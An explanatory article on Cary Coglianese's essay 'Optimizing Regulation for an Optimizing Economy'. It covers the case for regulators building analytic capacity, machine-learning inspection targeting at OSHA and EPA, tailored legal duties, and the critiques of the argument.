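# Cary Coglianese's "Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy" and the case for data-driven regulators

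## What is the essay, and what does it mean by an "optimizing economy"?

*Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy* (2018) is a short essay by Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, the body of law that governs how public agencies act. Coglianese argues that businesses increasingly use technology to fit what they sell to the individual customer, and he calls the part of the economy that works this way the "optimizing economy". Government, he says, still works mostly through general rules, a gap he had named the "optimization mismatch" two years earlier. He thinks regulators will need skills, data and computers closer to those of the firms they oversee. The essay, revised from a 2016 book chapter, takes up the first 13 pages of the fourth volume of the University of Pennsylvania Journal of Law and Public Affairs.

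Coglianese has a law degree and a doctorate in political science, and he teaches both subjects at the University of Pennsylvania. He specializes in administrative law and regulatory processes, with an emphasis on empirical tests of how well different regulatory approaches work, according to a biography on file with the U.S. Congress (2023). He is the founding director of the Penn Program on Regulation, which began in 2006 and brings together more than 60 faculty members and researchers from across the university.

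### From "government" to "regulation"

Coglianese first made the argument in *Optimizing Government for an Optimizing Economy* (2016), an essay in the *New Entrepreneurial Growth Agenda*, an online collection that Dane Stangler edited. The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, a philanthropy that supports education and entrepreneurship, released the collection on 17 February 2016. The foundation was worried that fewer Americans were starting businesses, and in 2014 it had begun a two-year search for remedies. On the day of the release, its president, Wendy Guillies (2016), said in the *2016 State of Entrepreneurship Address* that the rate of new business creation was about half of what it had been in the 1980s.

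That day, Guillies said that many regulations protect established firms against newcomers, and that policies based on a company's size can hinder one that is growing fast. Coglianese instead wanted a government able to do more, which also fit the collection. In *Making Entrepreneurial Growth Vibrant Again*, a statement addressed to members of Congress, the Kauffman Foundation had already listed "smart regulating in an era of increasing technological complexity" among its planned themes. The foundation's *New Entrepreneurial Growth Policy Recommendations* (2019) include both clearing away outdated regulatory processes and giving regulators enough resources to balance innovation against its effects.

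During the 2016–2017 academic year, Coglianese led *Optimizing Government*, a Penn Program on Regulation project on machine learning in the public sector that ran seven workshops. The revised essay followed in 2018.

The abstracts of the 2016 chapter and the 2018 essay match almost word for word. They describe the same businesses, the same difficulty for government and the same proposed remedies. Coglianese mostly replaced references to government with references to regulation. The optimizing economy's demand for "an increasingly smart, optimizing government" became a demand for an optimizing "system of regulatory oversight". The government workforce became the regulatory workforce, and "government regulators" replaced "the government" as protectors of the public from market failures. In the opening sentence, "entrepreneurial growth" became "economic activity". The essay's keywords also omit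 entrepreneurship and add risk and regulatory management.

Some of this probably reflects a change of audience, since a law journal's readers have no special interest in start-ups. But it also narrows the claim. The 2018 version has to hold only for the agencies that oversee business, whereas a case for "optimizing government" would also have to cover collecting taxes, paying pensions and running schools.

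### Regulators and market failures

Regulations specify what people and organizations must and must not do, as the social scientist Lane Kenworthy explains in *Regulatory policy* (2025). A regulator is the agency that writes and enforces them. It issues binding general rules through a procedure called rulemaking, usually after the public has had a chance to comment. It may also grant licences, send out inspectors and fine firms that break its rules.

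Kenworthy distinguishes economic regulation, which covers prices, output, service and entry into an industry, from social regulation, which began on a large scale in the United States in the late 1960s and covers matters such as consumer protection. A city taxi commission is doing economic regulation when it caps the number of cabs and sets the fare, and social regulation when it checks the cabs' brakes.

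The standard justification for all this is market failure, meaning that buyers and sellers left to themselves produce a wasteful or harmful result. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations and how can we improve them* has a list of four types:

- excess market power, where a firm faces too little competition;
- negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the deal;
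- information asymmetries, where one side knows much more than the other;
- the "tragedy of the commons", where many users together wear out a resource that none of them owns.

These failures are easy to find among the businesses Coglianese writes about. A passenger cannot inspect the brakes of a stranger's car before getting in, and star ratings help only a little, because passengers mostly rate what they can see. A family living next to a holiday flat puts up with noise from its guests but receives none of the rent. In both versions, Coglianese maintains that government will still have a crucial role in protecting the public from such failures, however much the technology improves.

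### Machine learning and ordinary regression

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict new cases, without a person specifying the full formula. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics* (2022), called it a branch of computational statistics and suggested thinking of AI as "prediction technology".

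Take a lender who wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. In a conventional regression, an analyst writes down the form of the answer first, for instance:

risk score = a + (b × income) + (c × debt)

The computer then finds only the values of a, b and c that best fit the record of past loans. The analyst has already decided that income and debt are what matter, and that each extra dollar of debt adds the same amount to the score for every borrower. If debt is dangerous mainly for people whose income varies a lot from month to month, this formula will miss that unless the analyst suspects it and adds a term for it.

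With machine learning, the analyst can give the algorithm many more variables and let it search for the form of the relationship. A decision tree, one of the simpler methods, tries many ways of splitting past borrowers into two groups and keeps the split that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. It then splits each group the same way, and so on. If borrowers with both debt and irregular income are especially likely to default, and the data are good enough to show it, the tree can find that pattern without anyone having guessed it beforehand.

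A method this flexible can also fit chance patterns in its data, so analysts test its predictions on loans that weren't used to build the model. People still choose the outcome to predict, the data to use, and how complicated the model may become. The line between machine learning and regression is also blurry, since many practitioners count a regression that selects its own variables as machine learning. The main drawback of machine learning is that its results are harder to interpret. Anyone can read three coefficients, but the better-performing methods often average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

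### The three features

Jessica Bassett set out the chapter's definitions in *Smarter Regulation for the "Optimizing Economy"*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese's own program sponsors the Review, which is student-edited, so this is a friendly summary. According to Bassett, Coglianese sees the new businesses as more than additions to the economy because they are optimizations "of existing resources, goods, and services", as with Uber, which did not need to build any cars.

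The chapter's optimizing economy has three characteristics. The first is customization, which means adjusting a product or service to the person who will use it. The second is reliance on machine learning, as when Google analyzes a person's search history to predict what they might want to see. The third is better use of distributed resources, which are things that belong to many separate owners. Calo and Rosenblat (2017), in *The Taking Economy*, a law review article about Uber, use the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's phrase "excess capacity" for the same idea. For example, a car that only its owner drives is parked much of the time.

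Coglianese calls what the three have in common "contextualization," which means adjusting a product, service or match to the particular person or situation. The word is still in the first sentence of the 2018 abstract, but there he describes only two forms of it, customizing goods and services and refining the matches between available resources and interested buyers. Machine learning is now listed in the keywords instead. That seems better, because a customer can notice a customized product or a quicker match, while machine learning is a tool for producing them, and some of Coglianese's examples don't use it.

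The category is also wider than the "sharing economy", which was the more common label at the time and is a keyword of both versions. *The Ridesharing Revolution* (2017), a survey of research on ride platforms, says the sharing economy has no widely agreed definition, but its examples are all of one type: Uber and Lyft for rides, Airbnb for rooms, and WeWork for office space. Kevin Werbach, writing about regulation of the digital economy in *Lessons for Policymakers and Regulators on the (Predictable) Future*, treated Uber and Airbnb as forerunners of an "Internet of the World", an expanding web of transactions. Coglianese's category includes Uber and Airbnb, but also drugs matched to a patient's genes, which involve neither sharing nor a platform.

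### What each business optimizes, and for whom

Uber optimizes the pairing of riders with nearby drivers. Riders wait less, drivers spend less time with an empty car, and Uber takes a cut of the fare. Airbnb pairs travellers with hosts who have an idle bedroom or flat. Travellers get an alternative to what Bassett calls "a cramped hotel room", and hosts earn money from the space. Because the two parties have never met, the platform also has to make them willing to deal with each other. Calo and Rosenblat include this in their definition of the sharing economy as techniques that "facilitate trusted transactions between strangers".

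Neither Uber nor Airbnb needs much machine learning for its basic service. A dispatcher with a live map and the rule "send the nearest free car" could run a crude version of Uber. Airbnb could get by with a searchable list, a payment system and guest reviews. Both companies use machine learning to improve the match, for example by estimating arrival times or ranking listings. But the main gain came from making it easy for buyers and sellers to find each other. *The Ridesharing Revolution* explains the two companies in the same way.

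Netflix and Google recommendations are the reverse of matching parked cars with passengers. Netflix can send a film to a million households at once, but its subscribers have limited time and patience, which its recommendations save. It predicts which few titles out of thousands a subscriber would like tonight from what that person and others have watched. Without these predictions, subscribers would have only a catalogue. In *From Maps to Apps*, a lecture he gave while at the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, Stefan Hunt (2017) grouped Google's search results with Facebook's stories and Spotify's recommendations. He added that algorithms also determine what people do not see, such as emails blocked as spam.

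It can be hard to say whom these services optimize for. Netflix subscribers want a good film, while the company wants them to renew. People searching on Google want an answer, but Google earns its money from advertising. Most of the time one recommendation can serve both sides. When it can't, the algorithm still pursues the goal the company set. Similarly, the assignment of Uber cars that brings in the most fares over an evening may not be the best one for a given driver. Coglianese's abstracts describe the optimizing economy from the buyer's side, as goods that fit better and matches that work better. That fairly describes what customers like about it, but optimizing always serves some goal, and a regulator will want to know whose goal it is.

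Bassett's examples also include the self-driving car that Google was then developing, a project that has since become the robotaxi company Waymo. The car depends on machine learning more than any of the other examples, because no engineer could write a rule for every way a pedestrian might step off a kerb. But it customizes rather little, since every passenger gets much the same ride.

Fintech does not fall on one side or the other. The word is short for financial technology, and Saule Omarova, in *Dealing with Disruption*, calls it a loosely defined term for technology-enabled innovation in financial services. The varieties that Brian Knight (2018) lists in *Creating Pro-Innovation Fintech Regulation* show how loose it is:

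- Peer-to-peer lending connects people who have money to spare with people who want to borrow it. This is Airbnb with savings in place of bedrooms, and cheap matching does most of the work.
- Algorithmic underwriting uses unusual data sets to judge the credit of people whom traditional methods serve poorly. The borrower may get a loan that a bank would have refused, and the lender gets a better estimate of its risk. Prediction is the whole product here, and machine learning is the natural tool.
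- Automated investment advice fits a portfolio to the client at a fraction of an adviser's fee. It is customization, but a questionnaire about age and appetite for risk, plus some fixed rules, can be enough to produce it.

Precision medicine, the last of the examples, means choosing or adjusting treatment according to a patient's own biology, often their genes. The patient may get a drug that works better or does less harm. For example, people with certain gene variants break down warfarin, a common blood thinner, slowly and need a smaller dose. A doctor can set that dose using a test result and a dosing table, without an algorithm that learns, although machine learning may well help researchers find such variants in the first place. Precision medicine also doesn't resemble a marketplace of idle resources.

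Agencies would need different things to oversee the various businesses that Coglianese groups together. A city that wants to police holiday lets mainly needs records of which flats were let on which nights, which Airbnb holds. A spreadsheet is enough to analyze them for most purposes. An agency that wants to know whether a lender's model treats applicants fairly could have all the company's records and still be unable to tell, unless someone on its staff knows how to test a model.

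## Why does the essay say regulators must build their own analytic capacity?

Coglianese starts from a difference between how businesses sell and how governments make rules, and he ends with what regulators need. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Businesses increasingly fit products, services and matches to the individual.
2. Government oversees business mainly through general rules, which aim to treat everyone equally.
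3. Business and government therefore work in different ways, which is the optimization mismatch.
4. New and varied products make risks harder for government to identify and monitor.
5. Markets will keep failing, so the public will still need protection.
6. Regulators therefore need their own capacity to optimize.

Most of this appears in the abstracts of both versions. The phrase "optimization mismatch" and the details about risk come from the 2016 chapter, as The Regulatory Review summarized it.

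The contrast between individual products and general law is a little too sharp. Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, points out that law already varies with context, since drivers owe more care on a dark, rainy night. The difference is one of degree, but it is still large, because a rule like that depends on a few facts that anyone can see, while an online lender may look at hundreds of facts about each applicant.

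### Risks that are hard to see

The chapter's example of a risk that is hard to monitor is a drug made to suit one patient's genes. A conventional drug factory makes millions of identical pills, so researchers can give them to thousands of people and compare those people with others who did not take them, and an inspector can test a few pills to learn about a whole batch.

Neither method works well for a drug that only one person will take. There are no other patients to compare, testing uses up part of the medicine, and a good result reveals little about the drug the company makes for its next customer. The regulator has to judge how the company designs and makes each drug, which takes more expertise than checking pills. Coglianese wrote that the precision of such products "makes the government's job in overseeing product quality that much harder".

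He also argued that the optimizing economy is so new that it is hard to tell what its risks are, or whether it has any. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law review article, similarly argues that when regulators first learn of a technology, the facts they most need do not yet exist. Regulators at the time did not know whether fracking contaminates groundwater, whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, or how autonomous vehicles would affect the rate of collisions. The article adds that many kinds of regulation are politically possible while a technology is young, but that this period can end quickly as interest groups and habits form around it, so an agency that waits for good evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

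Fracking and e-cigarettes, though, were hard to regulate because they were new, and neither is individualized. So the point about risk gives regulators a reason to learn faster, but much of that reason would remain even if every business sold the same thing to everyone.

### Four steps and two errors

Coglianese recommends that regulators build a more analytically skilled workforce, improve their computing, collect more complete data, and apply policy lessons from earlier periods of innovation. In the 2016 chapter, he also wanted to combine databases across the federal government.

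Coglianese's later writing describes some of the work involved in building this capacity. In *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future*, Coglianese (2020) noted that more than a third of federal employees would be eligible to retire by 2020, which he saw as a chance to hire people with analytic skills. In a 2021 article on regulating new technology, he cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that three-quarters of federal spending on information technology went to supporting old systems. He also called for common identifiers to link separate data sets. For example, the environmental agency might list a factory as "Smith Chemical" while the workplace safety agency lists it under its parent company's name. Without a shared number for the site, an analyst may never notice that the plant with the leaking tank is also the one with the injured workers.

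The chapter also warned that government must neither ignore the risks of the new economy nor stifle innovation. An agency might have to decide which of 100 new lending models to allow, when ten of them would do serious harm and it can't tell which. If it is strict, it will block many good models along with the bad ones, but if it is lenient, it will let most of the bad ones through. Changing how strict it is only trades one error for the other, so to make fewer of both, the agency has to get better at telling harmful models from harmless ones.

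This seems a better argument for analytic capacity than the mismatch. It assumes only that regulators often cannot tell good products from bad, and that skilled staff with good data could do so more often.

### Three meanings of "optimizing regulation"

An agency could "optimize" in at least three ways. It could learn to understand the algorithms that firms use, use its own algorithms to direct enforcement (for example, by choosing which sites to inspect), or tailor legal duties to each firm. An agency could do any of these alone, and the mismatch supports some more strongly than others.

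The essay gives the most support to the need for regulators to understand firms' algorithms. General rules can govern individualized products well. A ban on racial discrimination in lending is the same for every lender, and it covers a million loans at a million different interest rates. But checking that lenders obey the ban is harder when a model sets a separate rate for each applicant than when a bank posts one rate for anyone to read. Nobody can tell from a single offer whether the bank discriminates, so the agency needs staff who can test the model.

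Coglianese and Lai (2021) give a similar example from price-fixing in *Antitrust by Algorithm*. An online poster seller pleaded guilty in 2015 to using algorithms to fix prices on Amazon with other dealers. The old prohibition covered the new method without any change. But Coglianese and Lai warn that collusion through pricing algorithms could be hard to detect, and that some of it might leave no evidence of an agreement. They conclude that antitrust authorities need to be able to analyze markets quickly and accurately, and they cite the 2018 essay in a footnote for a similar argument about regulators in general.

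Regulators have a different reason to use algorithms to direct enforcement, which is that inspectors are scarce. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency can inspect no more than about a tenth of the facilities with water discharge permits each year, according to Coglianese's 2020 paper. Many of these facilities are ordinary factories and sewage works that customize nothing, but the agency would still want to know which to visit first. The optimizing economy makes the shortage worse where it replaces a few large sites with many small ones. A fire inspector can see 500 hotel rooms in one visit but would have to go to 500 addresses to see as many spare bedrooms on Airbnb.

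The obvious way to close the "mismatch" between individualized business and generalized law is to tailor legal duties too. Coglianese's four steps do not include this, but he raised the idea in 2020. He noted that people are used to customized recommendations from Amazon and Netflix and asked, "Why not make regulatory obligations customized too?" He thought many business leaders would welcome a performance target set for each industrial facility in place of crude uniform rules.

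But a difference between business and government is a defect only if the two ought to be alike. A court needs a reason to treat litigants differently, while a shop may serve its customers well by doing so.

### What tailored duties would cost

Tailoring can save a lot of money. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the regulator wants to cut the total by 60 tonnes. The older plant can cut a tonne for $10, and the newer one, which has already made the easy improvements, for $50. A uniform rule makes each plant cut 30 tonnes:

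(30 × $10) + (30 × $50) = $1,800

If the regulator knows the plants' costs, it can order the older plant to make the whole cut:

60 × $10 = $600

The air is just as clean for a third of the price. But the older plant now pays $600 and its competitor pays nothing, so the older plant's owner may reasonably ask why the law demands so much more from one company than another. The owner also has a motive to exaggerate the plant's costs next time. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argue more broadly in the William & Mary Law Review that people and firms will give regulators incomplete or inaccurate information and try to manipulate the algorithms that set their duties.

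A general rule can sometimes produce the same saving. The regulator could give each plant permits to emit 70 tonnes and let them trade. The older plant would cut 60 tonnes and sell its 30 spare permits to the newer one for between $10 and $50 a tonne. The total cost is again $600, and the regulator doesn't need to know what cuts cost at either plant. Trading is less suitable for a pollutant that mainly harms people nearby, because it matters which plant makes the cut.

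In *Law is Impersonal*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2022) similarly distinguishes better general rules from a separate law for each person. He does not object to a parking fine that rises with the driver's income, or to an income tax with many rates and allowances. Anyone can look up such a rule and check how it applies to them. He does object to a tax bill that a computer works out from someone's spending habits and other data, because the taxpayer would get no reason for the amount beyond the "say-so of the machine". He thinks this would be arbitrary government even if no official were corrupt.

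Endicott also rejects the comparison with personalized medicine, one of Coglianese's own examples of the optimizing economy. Doctors gain only lower costs from treating patients uniformly, but law often needs uniformity to achieve its purpose, as when everyone must drive on the same side of the road. Regulators could still tailor pollution limits, since nobody needs two factories to emit the same amount. But the success of customization in medicine or shopping is weak evidence that it would succeed in law.

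Tailored duties would also be harder to predict. *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024) examines how predictions about the same person can change from one version of a model to the next. Similarly, if an agency updates its model every year, a factory's estimated risk could rise even though nothing at the factory has changed, and its legal limit would tighten as a result. That would make it hard for a company to decide whether to buy filters that will last 20 years. A uniform limit can change too, but usually only after a rulemaking in which the company can object.

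Coglianese concedes in the 2020 paper that algorithms also need clearly defined objectives, and that environmental policy has only loose answers to questions such as how safe is safe enough. Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, thinks the problem is deeper because lawmakers often discover what they want while working out how to get it, and drop or revise goals along the way. An algorithm with a fixed objective cannot do that. A legislature could still change the objective every few years, so Klass's point seems strongest against a system that runs for long periods without review.

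In *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, Coglianese (2022) answers critics of tailoring by pointing out that ordinary rules are also imperfect, because they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A personalized system would only need to do better than that. This is the right comparison, but it has to include the losses in equal treatment and predictability, which a model's accuracy score does not measure.

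### Overconfident regulators

Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, worried about what officials would do with more data. Her essay *With Data, Will Regulators Show Humility or Hubris?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2015) predates both versions of Coglianese's. It begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could ever gather it all. Dudley doubted that big data had changed this. She expected it would tempt officials to design more detailed interventions, and she thought their agencies' focus on a single mission would lead them to discount evidence against the regulations they preferred. She also argued that customer reviews were making some regulation less necessary, because buyers could now learn from each other's experience.

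Coglianese answered the last of these points in 2021, though he addressed people who rely on markets in general and did not mention Dudley. He wrote that many consumers ignore even simple disclosures, and that information about new technology may be too technical to help them. That is why the United States has experts test drugs for patients instead of relying on labels. Disclosure is even less effective against harms to other people. If a financial product makes the whole banking system more fragile, its buyers have little reason to complain.

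Hayek's argument also fits the new businesses less well than it fitted the economy of 1945. Uber collects its drivers' and riders' locations and sets fares by algorithm. Much of the scattered knowledge in that market is already on one company's servers, and the regulator only has to understand what the company has collected. Uber still has to compete with Lyft, and no agency faces that kind of pressure, so Dudley could fairly say that Uber suffers for its mistakes sooner than a regulator would.

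Dudley's worry about bias is harder to answer. An official with little data can be just as biased as one with a lot, so bias is no reason to keep data from regulators. Data can also correct some mistakes. If a model predicts that a group of restaurants will fail inspection and nearly all pass, its makers will learn that it was wrong. But the mistake Dudley feared most was regulating a problem that should have been left alone, and no inspection can reveal that.

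Hurwitz and Manne (2023) suggest a way to act on Dudley's warning. They argue that agencies rarely have enough information for "optimizing regulation" when they write a rule, and that they should treat regulation as a process of discovery. An agency that worked this way would need good analysts to find out which of its rules had failed. Dudley also wanted policies that allow experiments, particularly at state and local level. Her objection therefore applies most to tailored duties, which require an agency to know a great deal about every firm, and least to hiring people who can understand what firms are doing.

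### Old disruptions

Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) argue in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* that businesses have been outgrowing their regulations for more than a century. They criticize writing on Uber and Airbnb for treating the problem as new. In their view, regulations are usually written for a certain kind of business and no longer fit when another kind comes along.

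Franchising is one of the historical cases. American contract law assumed that both sides of a deal had roughly equal bargaining power, but the owner of a single franchised shop or petrol station had much less than the company whose brand it carried. Congress and the states eventually required franchisors to disclose more and to act in good faith. States also passed laws to protect car dealers from manufacturers. Decades later, some of those laws stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, although Tesla had no dealers to protect. A sensible protection had become a barrier to innovation, which is one of the two errors Coglianese describes.

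Biber and his co-authors give regulators four basic options, which they illustrate with Uber:

- *Block*: only licensed taxis may carry passengers, so Uber cannot operate.
- *Free Pass*: taxi rules continue to apply only to taxis, and Uber undercuts them.
- *OldReg*: the existing safety rules for taxis and their drivers apply to Uber too.
- *NewReg*: the city scraps the taxi regime and writes new rules about safety, privacy or environmental harm.

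To choose among them, a regulator first asks whether the current rules favour one form of business over another. The default is neutrality, which counts against both Block and Free Pass. The regulator then considers whether safety, discrimination or a similar concern justifies departing from it, and lastly whether people who relied on the old rules, such as owners of expensive taxi licences, deserve compensation.

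Very little of this requires data science. In 2015 the Tennessee attorney general had to decide whether Airbnb hosts owed hotel occupancy tax. He read the state's definition of a hotel and concluded that they did. If most disputes about new businesses are like that one, agencies need good lawyers and political courage more than machine learning.

Coglianese agrees with much of this. One of his four steps is to learn from earlier periods of innovation, and in 2021 he wrote that the problems of new technology resemble those regulators have long dealt with. The best reply is that regulators must still enforce a rule after choosing it. Everyone may agree that a rented room needs a safe way out in a fire, but a city must still find the rooms and check them. Some new businesses are also harder to examine than old ones. A lawyer could see that a franchise contract was unfair by reading it, but cannot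 judge a lending model that way.

### Information and power

Calo and Rosenblat accept that Uber and Airbnb create value, but they have a different complaint about how people describe these businesses. A platform sits between buyers and sellers, watches both, and designs everything either sees, so it can mislead them. Some passengers reported that the Uber app showed plenty of cars nearby, which vanished once they asked for a ride. Uber also charged passengers one price and paid drivers based on a lower one without telling the drivers, a practice it made more transparent in 2017.

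The word "optimizing" makes manipulation easy to miss, since a company may be optimizing for the lowest pay its drivers will accept. A regulator who thought of Uber mainly as an efficient matching service might not look for manipulation.

In Coglianese's defence, he expects market failures to continue, including information asymmetry. He and Lai later wrote that new technologies give firms opportunities for "rent-seeking", or taking a larger share of value without creating more of it. Calo and Rosenblat share many of his goals. They say that effective legal action must rest on a deeper understanding of what platforms do, and an agency without technical staff will struggle to gain that understanding.

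They add that the law must limit platforms' incentives to abuse their position, and analytic capacity cannot do that by itself. In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball against city officials who were trying to catch its drivers. Uber identified the officials by their phones, their location and other clues, and showed them a fake version of the app filled with ghost cars. An agency with excellent analysts and fast computers could still have collected and analyzed this fake data. To see the real cars, it would have needed the legal power to demand Uber's records, and penalties large enough to deter Uber from deceiving it. The four steps Coglianese lists in the abstract include neither.

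## Does machine learning make regulators more effective, and are they using it?

Most of the good evidence on machine learning in regulation concerns inspection targeting, which means choosing which sites to inspect when inspectors can visit only a few. This choice matters at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law. Adam Finkel, a former OSHA official then at the Penn Program on Regulation, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that OSHA inspectors could visit about 100,000 of more than 8 million workplaces a year. At that rate, an average workplace would be visited once every 80 years.

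### How inspection targeting works

1. The agency gathers the results of past inspections, with facts about each site.
2. Analysts link those results to other records on the same sites, such as pollution reports or credit scores.
3. An algorithm finds patterns that separate the sites that failed from those that passed, and uses them to predict a risk for every site, including sites nobody has visited.
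4. The agency ranks the sites by predicted risk.
5. Inspectors work down the list until the money runs out.
6. Analysts add the new results to the data and retrain the model.

To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agency oversees 1,000 plants, 50 of them are in violation, and it can afford 100 inspections. If it picks plants at random, it should expect to catch five violators:

100 × (50 ÷ 1,000) = 5

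If a model manages to put 25 of the 50 violators among its top 100, the agency catches 25 for the same money.

But suppose 200 of the plants are small workshops that inspectors have never visited, and 20 of the violators are among them. The model was trained on no workshop inspections, so it may give all the workshops low scores. The ranked list would still look excellent, because inspectors using it would find 25 of the 30 violators at the larger plants. But they would not visit the workshops, so next year's data would omit them too.

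The agency can fix this by giving up some of the visits that look most promising. If it uses 20 of the 100 to inspect workshops picked at random, it should find about two violators. That is 10 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for the larger plants as a whole, and the model can then learn that workshops are worth inspecting. Random visits also give owners with low scores a reason to keep obeying the law.

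### Finding more violations

The Penn Program on Regulation tried to improve the second step, linking records. At the time, OSHA chose workplaces for proactive visits based only on the injury rate each had reported for the previous year. Finkel and his colleagues combined OSHA's inspection records from 2008 and 2009 with Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records on air, water and hazardous waste, and Labor Department records on matters such as unpaid overtime. They were also adding data on firms' debts, credit and sales growth.

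In their early results, OSHA's penalties suggested that conditions were more than five times as severe at EPA's "problem sites" as at sites EPA had never inspected. Some of that gap may exist only because EPA visits factories more than offices, and factories are more dangerous. In 2020 Coglianese wrote that combining OSHA, EPA and financial data had "markedly improved" the accuracy of targeting, but he gave no figure. The project therefore supports his call for linked databases but doesn't show how much they would help.

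Coglianese wrote that machine learning could make EPA's targeting under the Clean Water Act as much as 600 percent more efficient. The figure comes from a 2018 study by three Stanford graduate students, Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks. They trained models on past inspections, using each facility's location, industry and history, and scored every facility. They compared four ways of using the scores, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018).

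The 600 percent gain, or seven times as many violations, comes from the version with the fewest constraints, which lets the agency send inspectors almost anywhere and ignore low-risk facilities. Real agencies can't do that. When the researchers gave every facility some minimum chance of a visit and allowed for the states' different inspection budgets, the projected number of violations found only doubled. That would still be a very good result for the price of some software. But nobody had visited the facilities on the new lists, and the models were trained on sites that inspectors had chosen, which is the same problem as with the workshops.

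EPA and University of Chicago researchers later used real inspections to test a model that predicted which sites were severely violating hazardous waste rules. The model exceeded EPA's historical success rate, but according to the university's E&E Lab, regulators remained unconvinced, so the researchers proposed a direct comparison. EPA staff and the model each selected their top sites from the large producers of hazardous waste, and inspectors visited both sets.

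The model raised the share of visits that found a severe violation by 79 percent, compared with an expected 46 percent, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* (The lab's own pages give the actual gain as 82 percent.) EPA's own picks had a detection rate of 22 percent in preliminary results from the University of Chicago (2019), so a 79 percent gain would mean a rate of about 39 percent. The model's data covered only about 2 percent of sites, and the researchers needed the test to learn whether that would ruin its predictions. EPA now uses the model nationwide.

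### Preventing more harm

An inspection can find violations without preventing many injuries. A foundry might have 20 serious injuries over the next five years without an OSHA inspection and 19 with one, because its managers ignore most of what inspectors tell them. A warehouse might have 10 without an inspection and six with one. If OSHA uses a model to inspect the workplace with the most predicted injuries, it will choose the foundry and prevent one injury, when inspecting the warehouse would have prevented four.

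Nobody can observe the same warehouse both with and without an inspection. Past inspections are also a poor guide, because OSHA did not choose those workplaces at random. Random assignment avoids this problem, since workplaces chosen by lottery should otherwise resemble those not chosen.

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates, and if a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose among them at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010. Their sample had 6,977 cases in which the software picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it did not. They found that an inspection led, on average, to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent drop.

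They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* estimates that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

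This helps agencies that have never run a lottery, because they can predict harm from ordinary records. Cases like my foundry and warehouse are possible but apparently not typical, and inspectors could usually prevent more injuries at places that had many. In one check, targeting predicted injuries did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The gains were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on data OSHA would have had at the time.

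The 9 percent estimate is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that the researchers' preplanned analysis found only 3 percent fewer serious injuries at workplaces the lottery picked. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100. But OSHA never reached some of the workplaces picked and later inspected many of the others, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. The 9 percent estimate is an attempt to correct for this. An earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4 percent fall in injury rates, so the effect is probably real. But the doubling is a calculation of what OSHA could have done, and it still needs a field test like EPA's.

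### Bias, gaming and unaccountable models

A targeting model can treat communities unequally even without data on race. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied EPA's plan to halve the rate of serious Clean Water Act violations between 2019 and 2022. A plant slightly over its limit counts the same toward that rate as one far over it. Among plants with individual permits and serious violations that reported nitrogen, the half closest to their limits accounted for 1.8 percent of the total overshoot, measured as a percentage of each plant's limit, while a single plant accounted for 40 percent.

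So it matters a lot whether a model predicts which facilities are in violation or by how much. When the researchers built both, the model that predicted only whether a facility was in violation directed attention to smaller facilities in whiter, more rural areas, and away from the worst violators in areas with more minority residents. EPA's plan also left out plants under "general" permits, which cover many similar sites at once. Whether a sewage plant had a general permit depended largely on its state's paperwork, and leaving these plants out also moved protection away from minority areas.

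Before sending anyone out, an agency can remedy this by comparing the lists that different objectives produce, as Benami and her colleagues did. An official who targets small violators by instinct may never notice who loses as a result. A model lets the agency find out in advance, although someone still has to decide which list is fairer.

Firms may also learn to game a model. A hog farmer who knows what raises his risk score can alter the figures he reports, or relax his standards once he knows it is low. Besides random visits, the Stanford researchers suggested retraining models regularly and examining whether self-reported data are worth the risk of manipulation.

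Johnson and colleagues looked for gaming at OSHA and found none. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for an inspection list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected by the end of the next year than those just below it. Yet reported rates did not bunch below the cutoff. Workplaces just above it that were not inspected did not become safer either, so the threat of inspection seems to have had little effect by itself. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until the inspector arrived, and it usually changed the cutoff every year. Firms therefore had little chance to game the cutoff, and they might behave differently if OSHA published a formula.

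That secrecy makes accountability harder. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* argues that an agency should state a model's purpose before building it, record who built it and what conflicts of interest they had, publish the code and data, and keep evaluating the results. It adds that publication alone is not enough, since most people cannot understand source code without help. It also warns that administrative law sometimes rewards agencies for opaque models.

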